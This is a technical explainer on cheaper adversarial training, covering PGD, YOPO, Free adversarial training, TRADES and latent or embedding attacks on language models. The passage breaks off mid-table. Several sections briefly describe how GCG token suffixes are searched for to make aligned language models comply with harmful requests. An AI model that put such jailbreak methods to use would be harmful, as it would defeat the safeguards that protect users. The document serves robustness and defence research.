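# Adversarial training with the adversary restricted to the first layer or to hidden activations

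## What adversarial training costs and where the adversary can be restricted

In adversarial training, developers attack a neural network throughout its training and train it on the resulting altered inputs to make it harder to fool. An image classifier that labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly can still fail on an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels someone has shifted by amounts too small for a person to notice. Language models have a similar weakness. A string of odd-looking tokens (the word pieces these models read) appended to a harmful request can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

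Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack is itself an optimisation problem, which the developer has to solve again for every batch of data. Most of the computing time goes into finding the alterations rather than updating the network's weights. Two families of methods reduce the computation by restricting the adversary, meaning the procedure that computes the alterations. In one, most of the attack's updates pass only through the first layer of the network. In the other, the attack alters the network's hidden activations instead of the input.

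### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; M_\theta(x,y), \qquad\text{with}\quad M_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The pairs come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the network's output fits the label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers as long as $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. $M_\theta(x,y)$ is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of $x$ can cause. For images,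 $\mathcal{S}$ usually lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. A common choice on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8$ on the scale from 0 to 255.

The inner maximisation looks for the worst allowed perturbation of one input. The outer minimisation changes the weights to reduce the average loss at those worst points. In practice, the developer finds a perturbed input, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem justifies this step for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for a real network, and they rely on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. An inner attack that uses less compute weakens the justification further, because a training step on a perturbation far from the true maximum may not reduce the worst-case loss.

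### The inner attack and its cost

The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent with $r$ steps, or PGD-r. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of $x$.
2. Run the network forward to obtain the loss, then backward to the input to obtain the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
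4. Project: put any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ back to the edge of its range.
5. Repeat from the second point until $r$ steps are complete, and train on the result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

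Each of the $r$ attack steps needs one full pass, meaning one forward and one backward computation through the whole network. The weight update needs one more, so a batch takes $r+1$ full passes, compared with one in ordinary training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts 11 forward and 11 backward passes for PGD-10. Training time can increase by a similar factor. In *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a large image classifier took 233 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 by ordinary training and 2,713 minutes with PGD-10, 11.6 times as long.

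The factor of 11 is too high because it treats all passes as equal. According to *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), a backward pass that computes only the gradient at the input takes about as much compute as a forward pass, while one that also computes the gradients of the weights takes about twice as much. An attack step then takes two units and a weight update three, so PGD-10 needs about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. Code that also computes weight gradients during the attack loses this saving. Measured ratios can be lower still. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch (one run through the training data) and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with PGD-20, a factor of 6.4, whereas counting passes equally gives 21. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models epoch time as a fixed amount plus an amount per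 attack step, and its reported times imply that one PGD step takes roughly half as long as an ordinary training step. Pass counts are therefore reasonable for comparing methods but don't predict training time well.

Training with fewer attack steps takes less computation but can make the classifier much less robust. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained with PGD-40 kept 96.56% accuracy under a 40-step attack, while one trained with PGD-5 kept 42.39%. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$ and needs only two passes per batch. However, it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack rises.

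Teymourian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized classifier, on CIFAR-10 by many methods. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, in per cent, on clean images and under three attacks, of which AutoAttack is the strongest. N-FGSM is FGSM with large random noise added before the step.

| Training method | Passes per batch (forward + backward) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
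|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 1 | 92.99 | 8.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 2 + 2 | 85.21 | 85.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 78.91 | 53.52 | 48.76 | 43.96 |
| PGD-2 | 3 + 3 | 83.78 | 53.48 | 46.70 | 42.24 |
| PGD-10 | 11 + 11 | 79.17 | 54.62 | 50.99 | 46.46 |

The FGSM-trained model does slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones, yet it has no robustness. Teymourian and colleagues trace this to the fixed size of the training perturbation. In a collapsed model, accuracy stayed high for a shift of 6/255 along the attack direction but dropped sharply for a shift of 2/255. The network had fitted the points where the training attack landed but remained vulnerable between those points and the clean images.

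Noise prevents the collapse here, and N-FGSM comes within three points of PGD-10 under AutoAttack with a fraction of the passes. N-FGSM is less dependable on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where the same architecture kept 9.15% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.41% for PGD-10. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) surveys other efficient methods, including FreeAT, which uses the same backward pass to compute the perturbation and the weight update. On images, a restricted adversary therefore has to be compared with fast one-step methods as well as with PGD-10.

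### Splitting the gradient at the first layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms them, and passes on a new list, and the numbers between layers are the network's activations. Write $f_0$ for the first layer and $g$ for all the later layers together, so that the network computes $g(f_0(x+\delta))$, and write $z = f_0(x+\delta)$ for the activations that leave the first layer. The chain rule of calculus then splits the gradient that PGD needs into two factors:

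$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \nabla_z L$$

The factor $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. The other factor is the first layer's derivative, which describes how its output changes with the pixels. If raising one activation by a unit raises the loss by 3, and raising a pixel by a unit raises that activation by 2, then the activation contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the pixel's gradient. The full gradient is the sum of these contributions over all the activations that the pixel influences.

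Nearly all of the attack's computation goes into $p$, which requires a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass through every layer except the first. Once $p$ is known, multiplying it by the first layer's derivative involves only that layer. PGD recomputes both factors at every step because changing the pixels changes the activations throughout the network, and therefore $p$.

### Two restrictions on the adversary

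You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, perturbs the input but saves computation by holding $p$ constant for several updates, during which only the first layer's part of the product changes. An attack of ten updates that recomputes $p$ at every second update needs five full passes, while PGD needs ten. The perturbation still consists of pixel changes within $\varepsilon$, so a real attacker could use every example that the model trains on. However, the longer $p$ stays constant, the further the computed direction may drift from the true gradient, and the weaker the training attack may become.

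The alternative is to move the perturbation itself to a hidden layer. If $h$ stands for the layers up to some chosen depth and $g$ now for the layers after it, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The attack now adds $\delta$ to the activations $h(x)$, and $\varepsilon$ measures distance between activations, so its scale is unrelated to that of pixel values. Repeated attack steps take less computation because they run only the layers after the perturbation. In image classifiers, one backward pass also gives an attack direction for several layers at once, because backpropagation computes the gradient at every hidden layer on its way to the input.

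The gain for language models has a different source, because text consists of discrete tokens, which an attacker cannot move a small distance along a gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automated search through such suffixes, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one, and repeats. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), one such attack requires hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

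However, a language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which can be changed in small steps. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore perturb the embeddings with ten gradient steps. They calculate that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, takes about 128.5 times as much computation per adversarial example, even though it also uses shortcuts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) similarly perturbs activations deeper in the model.

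These methods for language models avoid the token search but still need many forward and backward passes. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) counts about two of each per weight update for its own defence and calls it roughly 5.5 times as efficient as embedding-based and latent adversarial training (LAT). That implies the adversarial methods need about 11 of each, the same as PGD-10 on images. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step inner attack takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT.

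Moving the perturbation from the input to hidden activations also changes what the model learns to resist. The model may train on activations that no image or sequence of tokens can produce, and a small change to the input may push the activations outside the region that training covered. Robustness to hidden perturbations is therefore only indirect evidence of robustness to a real attacker, who can change nothing but pixels or text.

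### Measuring robustness through the real input

The standard measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It depends on the attack used. For one CIFAR-10 model, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Robustness should therefore be tested with an attack that takes more steps than the one used in training, though even a PGD attack with many steps can give a false result.

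One reason is gradient masking. PGD follows the gradient, so it stalls where the gradient is zero or misleading, even if adversarial examples are nearby. Overconfidence is enough to cause this, because when a classifier gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, and PGD, which had been almost useless against it, began to work. That model's accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

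That set is AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking does not hinder it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the figure in the original paper. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

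For language models, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended behaviour. Papers define success differently. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed an early convention and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule counts a nonsensical answer as a success and a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" as a failure. Xhonneux and colleagues instead used a trained classifier that earlier work had found to agree well with human judges.

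The measured success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Zou and colleagues report one figure averaged over all their adversarial prompts and another that counts a success if any prompt works, which is always at least as high. Strong attacks on text are so slow that test sets stay small. Xhonneux and colleagues evaluated their models on 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

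## How You Only Propagate Once computes its perturbations

Zhang and colleagues write each setting of YOPO as YOPO-m-n, where $m$ is the number of full passes per batch and $n$ is the number of perturbation updates after each pass. Each pass recomputes the gradient $p$, and the $n$ updates that follow reuse it. They derived the method from the maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, but the chain rule is enough to explain it.

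### The algorithm

For one batch of images, YOPO-m-n runs as follows:

1. Start each image's perturbation $\delta$ at a random point within $\varepsilon$.
2. Run one full pass on the perturbed images and store $p$.
3. Update $\delta$ $n$ times, each time multiplying the stored $p$ by the first layer's derivative at the current pixels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the new $\delta$, and add it to a running sum $U$.
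5. Repeat from the second point, starting from the current $\delta$, until $m$ rounds are complete.
6. Update all the weights once, using $U$.

In symbols, update $s$ of round $j$ is

$$\delta^{j,s+1} = \delta^{j,s} + \alpha\, p^{j}\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta^{j,s}), \qquad p^{j} = \nabla_z L \;\text{ at }\; z = f_0(x+\delta^{j,0})$$

The next round starts where this one ended, so $\delta^{j+1,0} = \delta^{j,n}$. The weight update, with learning rate $\beta$, is

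$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta U, \qquad U = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{j,n},\, y)$$

Zhang and colleagues leave the projection out of this formula. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) includes it in its version of the algorithm, so every update ends inside the allowed region.

Holding $p$ constant means assuming that the loss is linear in the first layer's output. The first layer's derivative is still exact, because each update recomputes it at the current pixels. In code, the update direction is the gradient of the scalar $p\cdot f_0(x+\delta)$, with $p$ treated as a constant, and is computed by ordinary backpropagation through one layer.

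### A worked example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, $x = 1$. The first layer is $f_0(u) = u^2$, and the rest of the network turns the first layer's output $z$ into a loss of $z^2/2$. Then $p = z$, and the first layer's derivative is $2(x+\delta)$. The table shows two updates from $\delta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, ignoring the limit $\varepsilon$. One column gives the results when $p$ is held constant, as in YOPO, and the other gives the results when the whole gradient is recomputed for each update.

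| | Frozen $p$ | Recomputed $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| First update: $p$ × derivative | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| $\delta$ after the first update | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second update: $p$ × derivative | 1 × 2.4 = 2.4 | 1.44 × 2.4 = 3.456 |
| $\delta$ after the second update | 0.44 | 0.546 |
| Loss (0.5 at the start) | 2.15 | 2.85 |

The first update is the same in both columns because $p$ is still correct. That update raises the first layer's output from 1 to 1.44, which also raises the true value of $p$, but YOPO keeps using $p = 1$. Its second step is therefore too short, and its attack ends with a lower loss. Recomputing the first layer's derivative recovers part of the difference, since an attack that reused the whole gradient would have reached only $\delta = 0.4$. Another round of YOPO would begin by recomputing $p$ at $\delta = 0.44$, where the correct value is about 2.07.

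The error depends strongly on the step size. With steps of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the gap between the two final perturbations shrinks from 0.106 to 0.023. The error also matters less if the attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does. An outdated $p$ then changes the result only for pixels where it reverses the gradient's sign, which never happens in this example.

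### How many updates one gradient can support

Seidman and colleagues analysed this error for networks in general. They proved that the difference between the frozen $p$ and the correct one is at most a constant times $\alpha(n-1)$, so it is zero for $n = 1$ and can grow with the step size and with the number of updates. From this they derived a limit on how far the best perturbation found in the attack can be from a true maximum, where the gradient would be zero. With $\alpha$ treated as fixed, the limit has the form

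$$\|\nabla_\delta L\|^2 \;\le\; A\,q^{\,mn+1} + B\,(n-1)^2$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the network, and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The term with $q$ shrinks as the total number of updates $mn$ grows, because a longer attack gets closer to the maximum. The term with $B$ grows with $n$, the number of updates made on each stored $p$. Increasing $m$, the number of full passes, shrinks the $q$ term without affecting the $B$ term, so Seidman and colleagues recommend as many full passes as the available compute allows. Increasing $n$ helps only until the error from the outdated $p$ outweighs the benefit of extra updates.

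They tested this prediction on MNIST by training classifiers for ten epochs with $m$ fixed at 5 or 10 and $n$ varying. In both cases, robust accuracy fell quickly once $n$ passed a certain point, even though the attack was making more updates. Their algorithm differs slightly from that of Zhang and colleagues because they trained on only the last perturbation of each batch.

The theorem is less informative about the networks people train in practice. It assumes that the loss has a single, smoothly curved peak within the allowed region. It also excludes ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, because ReLU's derivative jumps at zero. In the proof, the constant behind $B$ grows exponentially with the number of layers whenever layers can amplify changes in their input. The formula therefore explains why $n$ can be too large, but developers can't use it to choose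 $n$ for a deep network.

Zhang and colleagues chose $n$ by experiment. They report that YOPO matches PGD-r when $m \times n$ is a little larger than $r$, so a few extra updates, each needing little compute, make up for the less accurate direction. On CIFAR-10 they compared YOPO-5-3, which makes 15 updates, with PGD-10.

### Counting the cost

PGD-r needs $r+1$ full passes per batch. YOPO-m-n needs $m$ full passes and $m \times n$ passes through the first layer alone. If the first layer takes a fraction $c$ of the compute of a full pass, the total is $m + c\,mn$ full passes. The table uses $c = 0.02$ for illustration, since the true fraction depends on the architecture.

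| Method | Updates of the perturbation | Full passes | First-layer passes | Total in full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5.3 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3.3 |
| PGD-40 | 40 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| YOPO-5-10 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 6 |

Following the formula for $U$ exactly takes $m+1$ full passes rather than $m$, which brings the total for YOPO-5-3 to 6.3. The perturbation that ends one round also begins the next, so one full pass at that point can supply both the new $p$ and a weight gradient. The last perturbation has no round after it, so its weight gradient needs a separate pass. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues say the method takes "about" $m$ times as much computation as ordinary backpropagation. A developer could use exactly $m$ full passes by taking the weight gradient at the start of each round, but the model would then train on the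 random starting point instead of the final perturbation, which is usually the strongest.

Counting passes equally also favours YOPO, because its full passes compute weight gradients and most of PGD's do not. If a pass takes three units of compute with weight gradients and two without, PGD-10 needs 23 units per batch and YOPO-5-3 needs about 15.6, even with only five full passes. By this count, YOPO-5-3 uses about two thirds of the compute of PGD-10, rather than the roughly half implied by the table.

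### Reusing the intermediate perturbations

Savings per batch explain only part of the four- to fivefold speed-up that Zhang and colleagues report. On their poster, they attribute the rest to the reuse of "half-way" adversarial examples. PGD trains on the last perturbation and discards the others. YOPO-5-3 uses the perturbations after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 updates, so each image contributes five weight gradients. YOPO computes all five at the same weights and sums them for a single weight update. The earlier perturbations are usually weaker, so the model trains on a mixture of attack strengths.

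The hope is that training will then need fewer epochs. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with YOPO and 105 with PGD. Based on the totals in the table, YOPO-5-3 needs 40 × 5.3 = 212 full passes per batch over all of training, while PGD-10 needs 105 × 11 = 1,155. PGD-10 needs 5.4 times as many because it uses 2.1 times as many passes per batch in each epoch and trains for 2.6 times as many epochs.

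It is unclear how much of the shorter schedule is due to the reuse. Zhang and colleagues took the 105 epochs for PGD from common practice, and fewer might also have been enough. The initial learning rates also differed. YOPO's was $0.2/m$, which is equivalent to averaging instead of summing in $U$ and using a rate of 0.2, while PGD's was 0.05.

### The relation to free adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed a similar form of reuse at about the same time. Their method, Free-m, called FreeAT earlier, gets the perturbation and the weight update from one backward pass. It trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, updating both the pixels and the weights each time. It divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. Teymourian and colleagues still used it as a baseline in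 2026, with eight repetitions for ten epochs.

Zhang and colleagues describe Free-m as "essentially YOPO-m-1". When $n = 1$, YOPO computes a new $p$ for every perturbation update, so $p$ is never out of date and the attack uses the full gradient. Like Free-m, it gets the perturbation update and a weight gradient from the same pass. YOPO's contribution to the attack is therefore the additional $n-1$ updates through the first layer.

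Free-m updates the weights after every repetition, so each new perturbation is applied to a slightly different network from the one that produced it. YOPO-m-1 waits until it has finished with the batch before updating the weights. Zhang and colleagues chose this delay because of momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up across several perturbed versions of the same batch.

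Shafahi and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, without an attack, by repeating each batch $m$ times. A small $m$ had little effect on accuracy on clean images, but a large $m$ reduced it drastically.

The attacks also differ, despite the word "essentially". Free-m moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ at every update, whereas Zhang and colleagues used steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the allowed distance. Free-m also carries the final perturbation of one batch over to the next, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes, while YOPO draws a new random start each time.

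### Fitting YOPO to the TRADES objective

YOPO can also speed up adversarial training with a different loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that pushes the boundary between classes away from the data. Writing $f$ for the whole network, Zhang and colleagues give the objective as

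$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The consistency loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the network's output changes when the attack perturbs the image, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the balance between the two losses. Since $\delta$ appears only in the consistency loss, the inner attack maximizes the change in output without using the correct label. The standard version, TRADES-10, runs this attack for ten PGD steps.

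TRADES-YOPO-m-n keeps YOPO's two loops but computes $p$ from the consistency loss. Each round starts with a full pass that compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images and takes the gradient of their difference with respect to the first layer's output on the perturbed image. The method then makes $n$ updates through the first layer. It needs a random start because at $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical, so the consistency loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the perturbation would stay at zero.

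After $m$ rounds, the method updates the weights on the full TRADES loss, using only the final perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found that accumulating weight gradients from the intermediate perturbations did not help with this objective. The speedup therefore comes entirely from the split at the first layer. TRADES-YOPO-3-4 replaces ten full attack passes with three full passes and twelve passes through the first layer. It took less than half as long to train as TRADES-10 over the same 105 epochs. This comparison is better evidence for the split than the one with PGD, because the number of epochs also changed there.

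## The optimal-control argument and the problem of a linear first layer

Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. Their argument explains why the perturbation is directly tied only to the first layer, but it does not show that an attack with a constant $p$ is strong. In the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer is linear, so the extra updates amount to one longer step.

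### Training as a game between two players

A control problem has a state that changes step by step and a control chosen at each step to influence the state. Zhang and colleagues treat each layer of a network as one time step. The state $x_t$ is the activations entering layer $t$, and the control is that layer's weights $\theta_t$. The comparison fits residual networks (ResNets) best, because each of their blocks adds a correction to its input, much as a simulation of a moving object adds a small displacement at each time step.

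Adversarial training adds a second player, whose control is the perturbation $\delta$. Both players act on the same quantity $J$, which the weights should make small and the perturbation should make large. Mathematicians call this a differential game. For one image $x_0$ and a network of $T$ layers, it reads

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J = L(x_T,y) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_t(x_t,\theta_t)$$

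$$x_1 = f_0(x_0+\delta,\theta_0), \qquad x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t,\theta_t) \;\text{ for } t = 1,\dots,T-1$$

Here $R_t$ is a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights. The weights act at every step, but the adversary acts only once, before the first layer. Seidman and colleagues identify this as a special case of H-infinity control, the design of controllers to cope with the worst possible disturbance. Here the disturbance affects only the system's starting state.

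### The maximum principle

Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that any optimal solution of a control problem must satisfy. It breaks the problem into one smaller problem per time step, using a function called the Hamiltonian:

$$H_t(x_t,p_{t+1},\theta_t) = p_{t+1}\cdot f_t(x_t,\theta_t) - R_t(x_t,\theta_t)$$

The costate $p_{t+1}$ is a vector with one entry for each activation that leaves layer $t$. Without regularisation, each entry is the rate at which the final loss falls as that activation rises. The Hamiltonian is therefore high when a layer's output lowers the loss and adds little regularisation penalty.

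Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues applies the principle to adversarial training. Suppose that the weights $\theta^*$ and the perturbation $\delta^*$ solve the game. Then, under assumptions discussed below, costates exist that satisfy four conditions, written here for a single image:

$$\text{Forward:}\quad x^*_{t+1} = \nabla_p H_t = f_t(x^*_t,\theta^*_t), \quad\text{starting from } x_0+\delta^*$$

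$$\text{Backward:}\quad p^*_t = \nabla_x H_t, \quad\text{starting from } p^*_T = -\nabla L(x^*_T,y)$$

$$\text{Later layers:}\quad H_t(x^*_t,p^*_{t+1},\theta^*_t) \ge H_t(x^*_t,p^*_{t+1},\theta_t) \quad\text{for all } \theta_t$$

$$\text{First layer:}\quad H_0(x_0+\delta,p^*_1,\theta^*_0) \ge H_0(x_0+\delta^*,p^*_1,\theta^*_0) \ge H_0(x_0+\delta^*,p^*_1,\theta_0)$$

The last line holds for every allowed $\delta$ and every $\theta_0$. In words, the best weights of each layer maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, and the worst perturbation minimises the first layer's Hamiltonian. For a batch, the inequalities apply to sums over its images.

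The forward equation describes an ordinary run of the network, and the backward equation is backpropagation. The costate $p_1$ in the Hamiltonian gives the direction that lowers the loss. The $p$ that YOPO stores is the same gradient with the opposite sign, apart from a division by the batch size, so it gives the direction that raises the loss. The adversary therefore minimises $H_0$ in the theorem but increases $p\cdot f_0(x+\delta)$ in the algorithm.

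Zhang and colleagues also restate an earlier result that gradient ascent on the Hamiltonians gives the same weight updates as ordinary gradient descent on the loss. The version of YOPO that they trained with therefore requires only the chain rule, which they present in their slides as a simpler way to understand the method. However, the control view suggests a more general algorithm, which minimises $H_0$ completely, by any method, before it recomputes the costates.

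### How later layers enter the attack

The perturbation appears only in $H_0$ because the adversary adds it to the input, and only $f_0$ takes the input directly. Every later layer depends on the perturbation only through the activations it receives. If the adversary also altered the activations at layer 5, that change would appear in $H_5$.

The best perturbation depends on the later layers as well as the first. The reviewers of Zhang and colleagues also asked why YOPO must keep updating $p$ if only the first layer is coupled to the perturbation. It must do so because $p$, the costate, carries the influence of all the later layers and changes with the perturbation. The theorem separates the layers only once the correct costate is known, and computing it takes a full pass through the network.

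The theorem also does not show that the first layer is the right place for the split, because several consecutive layers can be treated as one. If a developer groups the first five layers as $f_0$, the perturbation again appears only in $H_0$. A deeper split requires more computation for each inner update, but it also lets the update account for more of the network's response to the changing pixels.

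### What the theorem does not establish

The maximum principle gives necessary conditions for an optimum, but a point that satisfies them may not be optimal, and they don't show how to find the optimum. The condition on $\delta^*$ uses $p_1^*$, the costate at the solution, which is unknown until the adversary has found the worst perturbation. YOPO has to use the $p$ of its current perturbation instead, which may be far from the solution.

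In control theory, this procedure of computing the states and costates, optimising the Hamiltonian and starting again is called the method of successive approximations. According to Seidman and colleagues, researchers showed in 1982 that such methods do not converge if the new control takes the system too far from the states used to compute the costates. YOPO may fail to converge for the same reason when it makes many or large updates with the same $p$.

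The proof for the perturbation also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues first prove the conditions on the weights. They approximate the network by a linear system around the solution, use a flat surface to separate the final states it can reach from those with a lower loss, and carry that surface back through the layers. This argument requires the set of outputs a layer can produce by changing its weights to be convex, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. They list this as an assumption and call it "extremely weak".

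The proof of the condition on the perturbation holds the weights fixed, reverses the sign of the loss and applies the same result with $\delta$ as the control. The set of outputs that the first layer can produce as the *pixels* vary must now be convex. The theorem does not assume this, and a nonlinear first layer can violate it.

For example, take a single pixel with value 0 that the adversary may change by $\delta$, where $|\delta| \le 1$. Suppose the first layer turns an input $u$ into two activations, $z_1 = \cos u$ and $z_2 = \sin u$, and the loss is $10 - z_1 - 10z_2^2$. All the functions are smooth and the weights are fixed, so the theorem's stated assumptions hold. The highest loss is 9, at $\delta = 0$, where the gradient with respect to the activations is $p = (-1, 0)$. With $p$ held at this value, the adversary's objective becomes $p\cdot f_0(\delta) = -\cos\delta$, which is lowest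 at $\delta = 0$ and highest at $\delta = \pm 1$. An adversary that fully optimised this objective would therefore move from the worst perturbation to one with a loss of 2.38.

This problem can't arise if the first layer is linear, because a linear layer turns the box of allowed perturbations into a convex set. That makes the theorem safer to apply, but the linearity also makes YOPO's extra updates redundant.

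The other difficulty is that the theorem requires layers with continuous second derivatives, whereas Zhang and colleagues experimented on ResNets, which use ReLU, as one of their reviewers pointed out in 2019. The algorithm still runs, since backpropagation gives a usable gradient except at the points where a ReLU switches on or off. As long as no ReLU switches, a network built only from linear layers and ReLUs is linear, and $p$ changes only because the loss function is curved. When a ReLU switches, $p$ can jump, however small the change in the pixels, so the error limit of Seidman and colleagues does not cover such networks.

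### Why a linear first layer adds nothing

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, a paper on fine-tuning language models with perturbed word embeddings, shared the concern about ReLU and added a more damaging objection. In the original YOPO code for ResNets, $f_0$ is the first convolution alone. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window, using the same weights at every position. It is therefore linear, apart from a possible constant:

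$$f_0(u) = Wu + b, \qquad \nabla_u f_0 = W$$

The matrix $W$ holds the convolution's weights, and the derivative equals $W$ whatever the pixels are. YOPO holds $p$ constant and recomputes only the first layer's derivative, but here that derivative never changes. Every inner update therefore moves the perturbation by the same amount, $\alpha v$ with $v = p\cdot W$. After $n$ updates,

$$\delta^{n} = \delta^{0} + n\alpha v$$

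This is one gradient step with a step size of $n\alpha$. The same holds when using only the sign of the gradient, because the sign of $v$ is also constant, so each pixel moves by $\alpha$ in the same direction $n$ times.

Clipping each pixel to its allowed range does not alter it either. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction is unaffected by clipping until it reaches the edge. After that, each further step takes it outside and the clipping puts it back on the edge. One long step followed by one clip ends at the same place:

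$$\delta^{n} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta^{0} + n\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(v)\big)$$

The table shows this for three pixels, with the CIFAR-10 settings of $\varepsilon = 8$ and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Starting perturbation | Direction | After one step of 2 | After two | After three | After a single step of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Up | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
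| 3 | Up | 5 | 7 | 8 (clipped from 9) | 8 (clipped from 9) |
| −5 | Down | −7 | −8 (clipped from −9) | −8 (clipped from −10) | −8 (clipped from −11) |

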